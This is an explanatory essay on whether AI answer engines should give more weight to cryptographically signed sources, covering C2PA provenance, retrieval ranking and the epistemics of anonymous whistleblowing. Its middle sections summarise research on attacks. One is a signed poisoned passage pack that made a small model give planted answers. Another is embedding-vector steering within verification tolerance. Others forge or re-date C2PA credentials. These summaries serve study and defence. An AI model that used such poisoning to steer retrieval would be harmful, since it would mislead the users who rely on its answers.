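# Should AI systems trust signed sources more, and what happens to anonymous whistleblowers?

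## What is a signed source, and where could an AI system give it weight?

A signed source is material, such as a news article, a photograph or a company statement, with a cryptographic signature that ties it to the holder of a particular key. Chatbots and AI search engines answer many questions from web pages, so they need a way to judge how reliable each page is. One proposal is to give signed material more weight, because convincing forgeries are now easy to make and a signature is one of the few marks on a file that a forger cannot transfer to another file. However, people who leak documents usually have good reasons not to sign them.

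Suppose a chemical company publishes a signed statement that its plant released nothing harmful into the river in March. Two days later, an unsigned memo appears on a document-sharing site. It appears to be by the plant's safety manager, and it describes a solvent spill on 11 March and an instruction to keep quiet about it. Someone living downstream asks a chatbot what happened. Software can verify that someone holding the company's key signed the denial, but it can't verify who wrote the memo. This is a real difference in what we know about the documents' origins, but it doesn't establish whether the spill happened.

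### From hash to trust list

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can practically construct two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes that are 256 bits long.

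A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. The pair is designed so that no one can feasibly work out the private key from the public key.

To sign its statement *m*, the company's software computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce the signature σ = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). A checker needs only the statement, the signature and the public key. It hashes the statement and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ), which returns yes or no. A yes means someone with the private key signed exactly this text. If anyone has altered a word since, H(*m*) is different and the check fails.

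Nothing so far connects the key to the company. Anyone can make a key pair in a second and put the company's name on it. A certificate provides the connection. It is a small file stating that a given public key belongs to a given name, and it is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks applicants before it issues certificates. The authority's own key needs vouching for too, perhaps by a higher authority, and the chain ends at a trust list, a published list of the certificate authorities or signers whose signatures a checking tool accepts. Whoever maintains the list decides who belongs on it, because that can't be settled mathematically.

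Web browsers have relied on the same technology for decades. When a search engine's crawler (the software that collects pages) fetches the statement from the company's own website over a secure connection, a certificate already identifies the site. But the certificate covers only the connection, so that assurance is lost once somebody copies the statement to a news aggregator or forwards it as an attachment. A signature can stay with the file, so it adds more when an AI system reads a copy than when it reads the original page.

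### What a C2PA record contains

The main industry standard for signing media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its signed records Content Credentials. Provenance here means the record of where content came from and how it was changed. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. According to C2PA's news page, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

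Each record has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, the claim gathers the assertions and connects them to the signer, and the claim signature seals the claim. Two assertions are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", a hash that ties the record to this particular file. In an example from the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), a camera records details of itself, adds a thumbnail and the hashes, signs the record and embeds it in the JPEG. An AI image generator does much the same. In C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the sample record for a generated picture gives the time of creation, the name and version of the software, and a standard code meaning that a trained model made the image. If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard,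 the program adds a new record that points back to the old one, so the file builds up a history. The record can also be stored in a separate "sidecar" file.

A checking tool recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It verifies the signature and checks that the certificate was in date and that its issuer had not revoked it. A time-stamp from an independent authority helps show that the signing happened while the certificate was still valid. Finally, the tool checks whether the chain of certificates ends on the trust list.

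What the user sees is simpler. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists these results:

- *Trusted*: the record is intact and the signer is on the C2PA Trust List.
- *Valid*: the record is intact, but the signer may not be on the list.
- *No Content Credentials found*: either the tool that made the file did not attach a record, or something stripped the record out along the way.

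The same guide advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". This is reasonable advice for a picture editor sorting photographs, but a search engine that applied it as a rule would penalize the leaked memo and nearly everything else on the web.

"Trusted" is a technical term here, and a misleading one for newcomers. C2PA states in the 2025 paper that its records do not indicate whether the provenance information is true. Since version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, the C2PA Trust List has been for certificates issued to hardware and software. A "trusted" result is therefore normally about a camera or an editing program, and the reader learns little from it about the newspaper or person using it. This can produce odd results. If the safety manager photographs the memo with a phone that signs its pictures, the photograph could be marked as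 trusted, while an ordinary press release on an ordinary web page has no record.

Checking tools can load lists other than C2PA's, and their users can keep a private list of signers they trust. An AI company that wanted to recognise publishers rather than cameras would need a list like these. Lists also change. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says on its *Trust lists* documentation page that an earlier interim list stopped taking new certificates on 1 January 2026, but that the group's public Verify tool still uses it. Two tools can therefore give different results for the same file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

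### Signed, identified, accredited, reliable

Discussions of signed sources tend to conflate four properties. For each property, the table gives an example of a source that has it and the earlier ones, but none of the later ones.

| Property | What it means | A source that stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | The signature checks out against some key | A blogger who signs every post with a home-made key and never gives a name |
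| Identified | Readers can connect the key to a real person or organisation | A nurse who signs an account of conditions on a ward under their own name, with no outlet behind them |
| Accredited | Some body has checked the source against a standard and put it on a list | A licensed newspaper that prints ministers' claims without checking them |
| Reliable | What the source publishes usually turns out to be true | A weather service with signed forecasts, official standing and a good record |

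The table lists four separate properties, not successive levels of trust. The memo's author may be entirely reliable while having none of the other three properties, and the chemical company may have the first three and be lying. A signature check tests only the first property. A certificate establishes the second if it names a person or organisation rather than a camera model. What accreditation shows depends on what the accrediting body examined, and lists of accredited publishers have their own entry rules. Reliability has to be judged from other evidence, such as a source's track record or its agreement with independent evidence.

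The terms "anonymous", "pseudonymous" and "unsigned" also mean different things. An anonymous source is one whose identity the reader does not know, though a journalist may know it. A pseudonymous source, like the blogger in the table, uses a lasting name or key with no link to a legal identity and can build a reputation under it. Merely unsigned material has no signature, but there is usually nothing secret about it, as with a town council's minutes, a hospital's visiting hours or a professor's home page. A signed source can also rely on an anonymous one, as when a newspaper signs an article based on information from an official it does not name.

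A rule against unsigned material would affect a few leakers and a very large number of people who never installed signing software.

### Where a signature could count in a retrieval system

A retrieval system is the part of an AI system that finds documents and passes them to the model before it answers. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners who want to appear in its AI answers, which roughly outlines how one large system works. According to Google, the model sends out several related queries at once, the company's core Search ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from its index, and further systems review those pages to write a response with links. A signature could be given weight at any of these steps, and its effect on the memo would depend greatly on which one.

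The first stage is indexing, when the crawler collects a page and stores it in a searchable form. A signature's hash covers the file as published, but retrieval systems commonly split pages into passages and discard the formatting, so a passage from a signed article can't be verified by itself. A system that will use signatures later therefore has to check them during indexing and store the result as a label. It could also refuse to index unsigned pages, but that would be the harshest policy available and would remove most of the index.

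When an AI system receives a question, it retrieves candidate documents that seem to match. It could filter by signature at this stage, dropping unsigned pages before comparing the candidates. This might make sense for a narrow tool, such as one that answers questions about a bank's own terms and conditions.

Ranking puts the candidates in order, and here the usual proposal is source weighting: letting an estimate of a source's reliability change how high its documents rank or how much they count in an answer. In its simplest form the score of a document *d* for a question *q* would be

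score(*d*) = relevance(*d*, *q*) + λ · *s*(*d*)

where *s*(*d*) is 1 if *d* has a trusted signature and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that the memo scores 0.80 for relevance, and that five signed pages repeating the company's denial score between 0.72 and 0.78. With no bonus the memo comes first. With λ = 0.10 the five pages rise to between 0.82 and 0.88, and the memo drops to sixth. If the system passes only five documents to the model, the model never sees the memo at all. The figures are made up, but the cut-off is a normal feature of these systems, and it means that a modest preference can have an all-or-nothing effect.

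At the reading stage, the system could attach a note to each passage, such as "signature valid, signer: the company", and let the model judge how much weight to give it. The model could then use the note when composing its answer. It could write "the company denies a spill that an unverified memo describes" rather than "there was no spill", because the signature supports only the attribution of the denial to the company. In the finished answer, a badge beside the citation link could show that a signature exists.

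Giving weight to a signature at an earlier stage can hide more from the resident. The resident can see what happens at the last two stages and can argue with it. If the answer calls the memo unverified, the resident can read the memo. A filter or a ranking bonus leaves no trace in the answer, so the resident has no way of knowing that a memo existed.

### How far adoption has got by late 2026

Signing is most mature for pictures, sound and video. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* cites Google's Pixel 10 phone and Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera as products that support Content Credentials. LinkedIn and YouTube display the records. C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications when it announced version 2.3 of the standard in February. Far fewer products have independent confirmation that they meet the standard.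 C2PA opened a formal conformance programme in June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 it had passed 54 products from 31 companies. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue to get in.

AI systems mostly read text, and the tools for signing text are new. The standard has covered PDFs and common Office formats for some years, so the company could have signed its denial as a PDF. Support for plain text arrived only with version 2.3, and version 2.4 sets out three methods. A publisher can encode the record in invisible Unicode characters within the text, place it in a comment block at the top of a structured file, or attach it to a web page through an HTML tag. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, implements all three. According to its description, the invisible characters survive copying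 and pasting. But a program that strips unusual characters would remove them, and one that extracts only the visible text of a web page would discard the HTML tag. Both steps are routine in preparing text for a language model, so a retrieval system would have to look for the record specifically.

Google's documents give no sign that its AI search features use signatures in ranking. In its guide to AI answers, Google tells website owners that these features rely on its core ranking and quality systems, and that sites need no special files or markup to appear. The guide never mentions signatures or Content Credentials, but this is weak evidence by itself because Google does not publish everything that goes into its rankings. Its documentation on image metadata is more specific, stating that Google may show C2PA information in "About this image" if the record uses version 2.1 or later and the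 certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA Trust List. Google's *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* set out that plan in 2024. The feature displays information to people who ask for it, and neither document mentions any effect on an image's position in the results.

Other companies may do things differently. OpenAI and Microsoft both belong to C2PA, but that doesn't show how ChatGPT or Copilot rank the pages they read. Search-marketing sites claim, without evidence, that signed pages already do better in AI answers. Google's documents contain no evidence for this either.

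## What does a valid signature prove, and what does it leave open?

If the chemical company's denial passes a signature check, the resident downstream knows which key signed it and that the text is unaltered. The resident still can't tell whether the signer worked in the press office or had stolen the key. The signing date is also unreliable unless an independent authority has time-stamped the signature.

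Engineers say that a text has integrity if it is unaltered, whether or not it is honest. The signature on the company's denial would verify even if the denial were a lie. It would also verify if the denial were accurate but misleading, such as "our monitors recorded no release" when the monitors were off on 11 March.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging each verification method by the specific claim it can support. A valid provenance record can support a claim about who handled a file and what they did to it, without establishing that the event in the picture took place.

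A signed record can also mislead by leaving something out. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 pictures with an AI model and embedded an invisible watermark in each to mark it as synthetic. They then attached signed C2PA records that described an ordinary edit in a photo program and omitted the field for disclosing AI origin. The standard doesn't require that field, so the records were valid even though the watermark in the same file contradicted what they implied. When the researchers checked the record and the watermark together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly. They signed the records with a test certificate they had made themselves, so a tool using the C2PA Trust List would not have marked these pictures as trusted. For that, a forger would need access to a listed product that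 would sign a record with the same omission.

### Impersonation and altered copies

The best argument for signatures is that they don't get easier to forge as fakes improve. If someone wanted to ruin the company with a false confession to the spill, an AI model could now produce the letterhead, the legal phrasing and a video of the chief executive apologising, so readers can no longer count on a forgery looking clumsy. But the forger still couldn't sign the confession without the company's private key. Signing an altered copy would also take that key, for example if a news aggregator's version of the statement changed "no solvent" to "some solvent".

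Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that signing protects authors from impersonation and helps readers tell sources they trust from bots. The researchers expect synthetic media to eventually outnumber authentic media, and attention to move as a result from labelling what AI made to certifying what cameras and microphones recorded. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the researchers are frank about the technology's limits.

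Few people will ever inspect a certificate, but AI systems are well placed to use this protection because software can check every copy of a statement in milliseconds and discard the altered ones.

But this protection depends on somebody expecting a signature. A forger who can't sign the false confession can publish it unsigned, or take a genuine signed file, strip out the record and edit the rest. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against having its records removed completely. So a chatbot would need to know that this company signs all its statements before it could treat an unsigned one as suspicious. That would justify a fairly narrow rule of distrusting unsigned material that supposedly comes from a source that always signs. The rule would flag the false confession but not the leaked memo, because nobody expects a safety manager to sign a leaked document with the company's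 key.

### A signed pack of false documents

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested what happens when false text arrives under a genuine signature. They built a small question-answering system that ran offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The system used a "pack" containing 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles, a search index and a signed list of hashes. Before loading a pack, the device verified the signature and every hash, which took about 4.4 milliseconds. For each question, it retrieved the three closest passages and gave them to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, with instructions to answer only from those passages or reply that the question was unanswerable.

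The researchers picked 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each one they wrote five short passages that restated the question and asserted a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950, signed the enlarged pack with the publisher's own key, and presented it to the device as an update. The pack passed every check because it was newer than the previous one, unexpired, compatible and correctly signed.

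Correct answers on the 30 questions fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave another answer to the last one.

The system's other safeguards hardly helped. One stops the model from answering when no passage is similar enough to the question, but the false passages repeated the question, so their similarity scores averaged 0.80, against a cut-off of 0.50. Two other checks tested whether the answer appeared in the retrieved passages and whether a second model judged that the passages supported it. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 passed both checks because the passages did support them.

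A commercial chatbot would probably not do this badly. The false passages filled 2.9 of the three available places on average, so the model seldom saw the genuine text. A system that draws on many publishers would often retrieve something that contradicted them. The researchers tested one small model on one device, and they work for a company that sells software in this area. But the failure of the signature check doesn't depend on the size of the model, because the publisher's key had signed both packs and the check used no other information.

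The signature check did stop outsiders. The device rejected a pack signed with an unknown key and another with an altered passage. To get past the check, an attacker has to steal the publisher's key, work for the publisher, or get false text past its editors. Signing therefore leaves the publisher to check the content, and a signed pack is about as reliable as that checking.

The same researchers found that a signature is weak evidence that material is current. When they gave the device nine invalid packs, a checker that tested only signatures and hashes accepted six, including an outdated pack, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key. A stricter checker that also tested version numbers, expiry dates, revocation and compatibility rejected all nine in almost the same time, although a pack that was signed with a revoked key but named the current one could fool their first version of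 it. Similarly, on the web, a safety notice that the company signed last year and has since withdrawn still carries a valid signature, so an AI system that finds a copy needs some other way to learn about the withdrawal.

### Signed text with misleading vectors

A careful editor could have spotted the false passages in the poisoned pack by reading them. In November, *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) described an attack that leaves the editor much less to find.

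Many retrieval systems convert each passage and each question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then look for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. Computing the vectors for 950 passages took the Raspberry Pi about 29 minutes, so publishers of such packs commonly supply them ready-made. The signature then covers the text and the vectors, but it doesn't prove that the vectors were computed from that text. A dishonest insider could ship unobjectionable passages with vectors chosen to push some of those passages to the top of the results.

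The obvious defence is to recompute the vectors and compare. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the results rarely match exactly and the checker has to allow some tolerance. The researchers worked out how much this gives away. Let θ₁ be the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ₂ the angle between the question and the closest wrong one. The margin is

*m* = θ₂ − θ₁

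If the checker accepts any vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least τ, an attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector towards the question by up to arccos τ. The wrong passage then ranks first whenever the margin *m* is less than arccos τ. In an invented example, the right passage lies at 40° from the question and the wrong one at 43°, a margin of 3°. Even a tolerance of τ = 0.998 allows a turn of 3.6°, so the attacker can bring the wrong passage to 39.4° and put it first.

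Real margins were small in the five document collections that the researchers examined. A tolerance the size of rounding error exposed up to 5.5% of questions, although much of that came from duplicate documents. A tolerance loose enough to allow for a common low-precision method of computing the vectors exposed 98–100%. Under that looser tolerance, an attack on the Raspberry Pi system cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%. The attackers' text included an editorial note that would have passed review.

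The proposed repair relies on the fact that databases usually store vectors in compressed form. The checker computes its own compressed codes, compares them with the supplied ones, settles borderline cases itself, and then stores its own codes in place of the publisher's. It accepted every honestly computed vector in samples from three kinds of computer. On the Raspberry Pi, it slowed the language model by 23–31% while it ran. A search engine that computes vectors from the pages it collects doesn't have to trust a publisher's vectors, though it still has to protect its stored index. The danger is greater for organisations that buy a ready-made collection and assume the signature guarantees the whole package.

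### Faults in the C2PA checks

All these attacks succeed even when the signature check works as intended. C2PA's checks also sometimes give the wrong result. Its two security goals are that checking tools detect tampering with a record and changes to the parts of the file that the record protects. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and ten colleagues (one at the US National Security Agency), reports that the standard and the tools built to it achieve neither goal.

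In one of its examples, Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

This can happen because C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional. It does so for privacy reasons, since the only method it permits involves an online query about the particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski's team would make the check compulsory and use downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which the standard currently forbids. The team argues that these lists would also be better for privacy.

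The team reported several other faults:

- **Dates.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. Checking tools then display the new date without a warning.
- **Locations.** The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location unprotected. The team changed the location in a photograph, and an approved tool displayed the false one.
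- **Expiry.** A picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
- **Certification.** C2PA's conformance programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and its assessors don't examine the source code.

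If an AI system gives signed material a ranking bonus, these faults could make the bonus depend on which checking tool its engineers installed. The forged Nikon picture would get the bonus with one tool but not with another, and a genuine picture could lose it just by getting older.

C2PA is more optimistic about expiry. *Content Credentials*, its technical specification, lets tools keep validating a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted time-stamp. This design is sensible, but it relies on the time-stamp, which Golaszewski's team was able to replace.

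Later versions have fixed some of the problems. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns. Young and colleagues note that, with version 2.3, the conformance programme also began setting security levels for signing certificates, so a checking tool can tell a well-protected signer from a weakly protected one.

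A high level does not guarantee that a signed picture is authentic or that its recorded time is accurate. In August, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated picture with a valid credential from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest level that C2PA currently defines. In October, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a record could still carry a misleading time under version 2.4. Both appeared on a personal blog, but readers can check the sample pictures with the public Verify tool.

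Golaszewski's team blames the way C2PA assembles its cryptography, not the underlying algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement in December (Anthropic, 2026) that unreleased AI models had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the statement, the companies don't name the algorithms or mention signatures, and they see no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

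### Real pictures that look fake

The Nikon and Pixel forgeries made synthetic pictures look real. Young and colleagues also examined how to make a real picture look synthetic, which may be more useful to somebody with something to hide. Suppose a resident photographs dead fish below the chemical plant. To discredit the picture, someone opens it in an AI editing program, retouches a few pixels of sky, and circulates the new version. The program attaches a signed record that correctly states that an AI tool modified the image. A crude checker reduces this to "AI-generated", and viewers dismiss a genuine photograph.

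The researchers propose showing more of the record. If the checker displays a thumbnail of the original and marks the region that changed, viewers can see that the fish were there before the edit. A retrieval system that stores a single label for each picture would lose this detail, so it would need to pass on what changed as well as the fact that AI was involved.

The study also laid out when a checker can be confident. It considered files that have a signed C2PA record, an invisible watermark, and a fingerprint (a hash that stays similar after small edits) stored in a database. It listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various errors and attacks. Only 20 justified high confidence. In these, either the signed record is present, valid and matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored record that matches it. A fingerprint match alone is never enough, because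 different files can have similar fingerprints.

High confidence in this sense means that the file and its record are unchanged since the signer signed them. The record's accuracy depends on the signer and on how secure the equipment was. The researchers were willing to vouch for accuracy when Microsoft had generated and signed a file on its own secure servers. They think a conventional offline camera can't reach this level of confidence unless its hardware includes a protected area for signing.

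They advise makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker signals for forensic investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence. They expect most files to produce no usable result until C2PA is more widespread. A chatbot that followed this advice would usually have nothing to report about a picture's provenance.

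## When does knowing who is speaking make a claim more believable?

Even if every signature check worked perfectly, the resident downstream would learn only that the company really issued its denial, and would still have to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers discuss such questions under the heading of testimony, which covers anything we believe because someone told us.

A speaker's identity sometimes matters. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a passer-by who tells you a sophisticated piece of mathematics. You have good reason to accept it if the passer-by is a mathematics professor you know, and very little if it's a nine-year-old. In his other example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the traffic. You believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Here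 you need to know whether the speaker can see the road. The speaker's name wouldn't tell you that, and a name helps only if it leads to information of that sort.

Knowing who wrote the memo could help the resident find out whether that person worked at the plant, understood its pipework, had been right before, and would lose a job or a professional licence by lying.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

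Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge directly. He considers five kinds of evidence and thinks track record may be the best. Laypeople can sometimes check whether an expert was right, because many claims that first take expertise to judge become easy to check later. For example, it takes an astronomer to say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to tell on the day. The resident could similarly compare the company's past statements about its discharges with what inspectors later found. An unknown author has no record to look up, although a pseudonymous author can build one. Goldman concedes that laypeople will only occasionally have access to such records.

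Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The chemical company has an obvious interest in denying a spill. The memo's author might have a motive too, such as a grudge over a missed promotion, but the resident can't investigate that without knowing who the author is.

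A layperson can also ask what other experts think and what credentials each side holds. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic.

The remaining evidence is the argument itself. A layperson usually can't assess the technical premises, but can notice when one side answers every point and the other never does. Goldman considers this a weak sign that the side that answers knows more, because a polished debater can give the same impression. If the memo gives a tank number and a time, and the company's reply ignores both, the resident has some evidence in the memo's favor without knowing who wrote it.

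### An anonymous report and a signed denial

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. To update a belief, you multiply the claim's odds by this ratio.

Suppose the claim is now that the company falsified its waste-water tests, and the resident initially gives this a 2% chance. Then an anonymous insider report appears. The probability of such a report is 0.10 if the company falsified the tests, since most insiders keep quiet, and 0.005 if it didn't, since detailed hoaxes are rare. The company responds with a signed denial. Nearly all accused companies deny wrongdoing, so the probability of a denial is 0.90 if the accusation is true and 0.98 if it is false.

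| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of falsified tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.020 | 2% |
| After the anonymous report | 0.10 / 0.005 = 20 | 0.408 | about 29% |
| After the signed denial | 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92 | 0.375 | about 27% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The unsigned document changes the resident's belief a lot because innocent companies are seldom the subject of one. The signature shows who issued the denial, but guilty companies issue denials too, so the denial hardly changes the resident's belief. If the resident couldn't tell whether the denial was genuine and ignored it, the probability would stay at 29%, so in this case verifying the signature changes it by at most two percentage points.

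The result depends heavily on the hoax rate of 0.005. If hoaxes were ten times as common, the ratio for the report would be 2, and the probability would rise only from 2% to about 4%. A reader who distrusts anonymous material is in effect claiming that hoaxes are common, which may well be true on some websites and false on others.

A denial can also count for more than it does here. If the company had to make it under oath, and the threat of prosecution led half of guilty companies to stay silent, a denial would lower the probability of guilt from 29% to about 17%. A signature could contribute to this by making a statement harder to disown. But most of the effect comes from the legal penalty, and many press releases carry little risk of one.

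Goldman uses the same mathematics to show when agreement adds nothing. Let *X* and *Y* be two sources that both assert a claim *H*. The second source adds support only if

P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* asserts *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* asserts *H*, and *H* is false)

If *Y* repeats whatever *X* says, the two sides are equal and *Y* can be ignored. A website that reprints 40% of the company's press releases, regardless of whether they are true, also adds no evidence. So if five signed pages carry the denial in this way, the resident's estimate should stay at 27%. A system that treated them as five independent denials would lower the estimate to 21%, even though all five signatures could be valid.

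One of the worst problems with anonymity is that readers can't easily tell whether two reports came from the same person. A second, independent insider report would have its own likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the probability from 29% to 89%. But if the same person wrote both, the second might add nothing. Somebody has to confirm that there are two people, even if the public never learns their names.

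### Why anonymity weakens an assertion

Sanford Goldberg's *Anonymous Assertions* (2013) gives a more general reason for caution. When people assert something, they normally accept that others may ask how they know, and that they will look bad if they have no answer. A careless speaker risks losing friends, status or a job. Listeners know this and rely on it, often without thinking about it. You have probably never met the reporter whose article you read in the *New York Times*, but you know the newspaper has a reputation to protect and checks its reporters' work.

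An anonymous speaker escapes most of this pressure, and the listener knows that and also has less information. Goldberg lists four kinds of information people use to judge an assertion: who the speaker is, how they came across, what they said, and the setting in which they said it. With an anonymous web page, often only the content is left. Goldberg asks how confident you would be that you could tell if a well-written page about an unfamiliar place was made up. He concludes that if two equally well-informed people received the same claim from the same speaker, one face to face and the other in an anonymous text, the first could be justified in believing it while the second was not.

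He leaves room for believing some anonymous claims. Anonymity gives a general reason for doubt, but specific evidence can outweigh it. A reader who knows the subject may recognise details that an outsider could hardly have guessed, and a long document gives readers more chances to catch a mistake than a short one. A chemical engineer might therefore reasonably believe the memo, while the resident should suspend judgment.

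Goldberg also describes a "security wall", in which a trusted person or group knows who the speaker is, lets through only worthy claims, and takes responsibility for them. A newspaper that vouches for an unnamed official works roughly this way. Vouching restores some of the missing pressure, but places it on the newspaper.

### Why accountability can suppress the truth

Holding people accountable for what they say also deters some of them from telling the truth. Karen Frost-Arnold makes this her central argument in *Trustworthiness and Truth*, which examines proposals to make internet users reveal their real names. She distinguishes avoiding false beliefs from acquiring true ones, two aims that people tend to confuse. A filter that blocks nearly everything is very good at preventing false beliefs, but it also prevents people from learning what is true.

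Frost-Arnold's examples involve people with good reasons to fear exposure. Criminals in Mexico have murdered citizen journalists who reported on the drug cartels. In Egypt, where people routinely dismissed complaints of street harassment or blamed the women who made them, a project called HarassMap collected anonymous reports and plotted them on a map. Requiring names would have prevented many of these reports. It would also have prevented criticisms of other people's mistakes, so Frost-Arnold argues that even someone who cares only about avoiding error should worry about losing those criticisms.

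The company example can illustrate her argument. If a rule requiring insiders to give their names cut the probability of a false report from 0.005 to 0.001, and of a true one from 0.10 to 0.02, the likelihood ratio would still be 20. Each report that arrived would be as convincing as before, but four-fifths of the true reports would never arrive. A reader judging one document needs only the ratio, but anyone designing a search engine or chatbot should also consider how its rules affect what people are willing to publish.

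Frost-Arnold takes objections to her view seriously. In 2011, a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* attracted a large Western audience with its account of the Syrian uprising. Tom MacMaster, an American living in Edinburgh, had invented its supposed author, Amina Arraf. The hoax spread false beliefs about Syria and gave people a reason to doubt genuine activists. Bloggers and journalists exposed it after investigating for six days. However, some of the early suspicion came from people who doubted that an openly lesbian woman could live in Damascus. A real gay Syrian blogger who had helped to raise the alarm also went back to hiding his sexuality on social media for his safety.

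She also reports that anonymous users made 97% of the vandalising edits in one study of Wikipedia. However, vandalism was only 4% of all edits, and another study found that unregistered users contributed about 31% of page versions. Together, these figures imply that about one anonymous edit in eight was vandalism. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different samples, but it illustrates how a group can be responsible for nearly all the abuse while most of its contributions are harmless.

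Knowing who is speaking can also make listeners less accurate. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), quoted by Frost-Arnold, calls it testimonial injustice when a speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer". This wrongs the speaker, and the listener misses something true, as when managers dismiss a cleaner's accurate account of the spill because they assume cleaners don't understand chemicals. Anonymity can hide the trait that triggers the prejudice, although the speaker's writing style may still reveal it.

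Anonymity can also protect people who harass the groups Fricker has in mind, and harassment can drive those groups out of a discussion. Frost-Arnold accepts that without civility rules and moderators to enforce them, anonymity may bring no overall benefit. Her argument therefore depends on how well a particular site is run, and she calls for more empirical research before anyone imposes accountability on a large scale.

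### When to defer to credentials

Everyone has to defer to experts about most things. Leiter (2022) points out in *The Epistemology of the Internet and the Regulation of Speech in America* that most of what we think we know about subjects such as evolution and climate change comes from authorities we rely on. Credentialism is the narrower practice of giving a speaker's formal standing more weight than it warrants as evidence of reliability when judging a claim.

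It is reasonable to defer to a speaker with a credential when the credential tests the ability that the question calls for and the people who award it have proved reliable. Goldman points out that laypeople can see some experts cure patients or land spacecraft. If those experts train and certify others, the trainees plausibly have similar abilities. A medical licence is therefore a good reason to believe a doctor's diagnosis, and most patients would be foolish to ignore what a licensed doctor tells them.

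The same reasoning shows where deference goes wrong. A chemistry professor deserves deference on whether a certain concentration of solvent kills fish, but knows less than a cleaner who was in the room about whether somebody opened a valve on 11 March. Sometimes the certifying profession has a poor record. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, whose 1994 book *House of Cards* argued that mental health professionals had far less real expertise than their qualifications suggested. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* and argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. That seems too strong for fields with quick and clear feedback, such as weather forecasting or engine repair, but it is a fair warning about long-range predictions.

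Credentials are also better evidence of competence than of honesty. A company's chief engineer, for example, may be better qualified than anyone to know whether there was a chemical spill, but may also have the strongest reasons to hide it.

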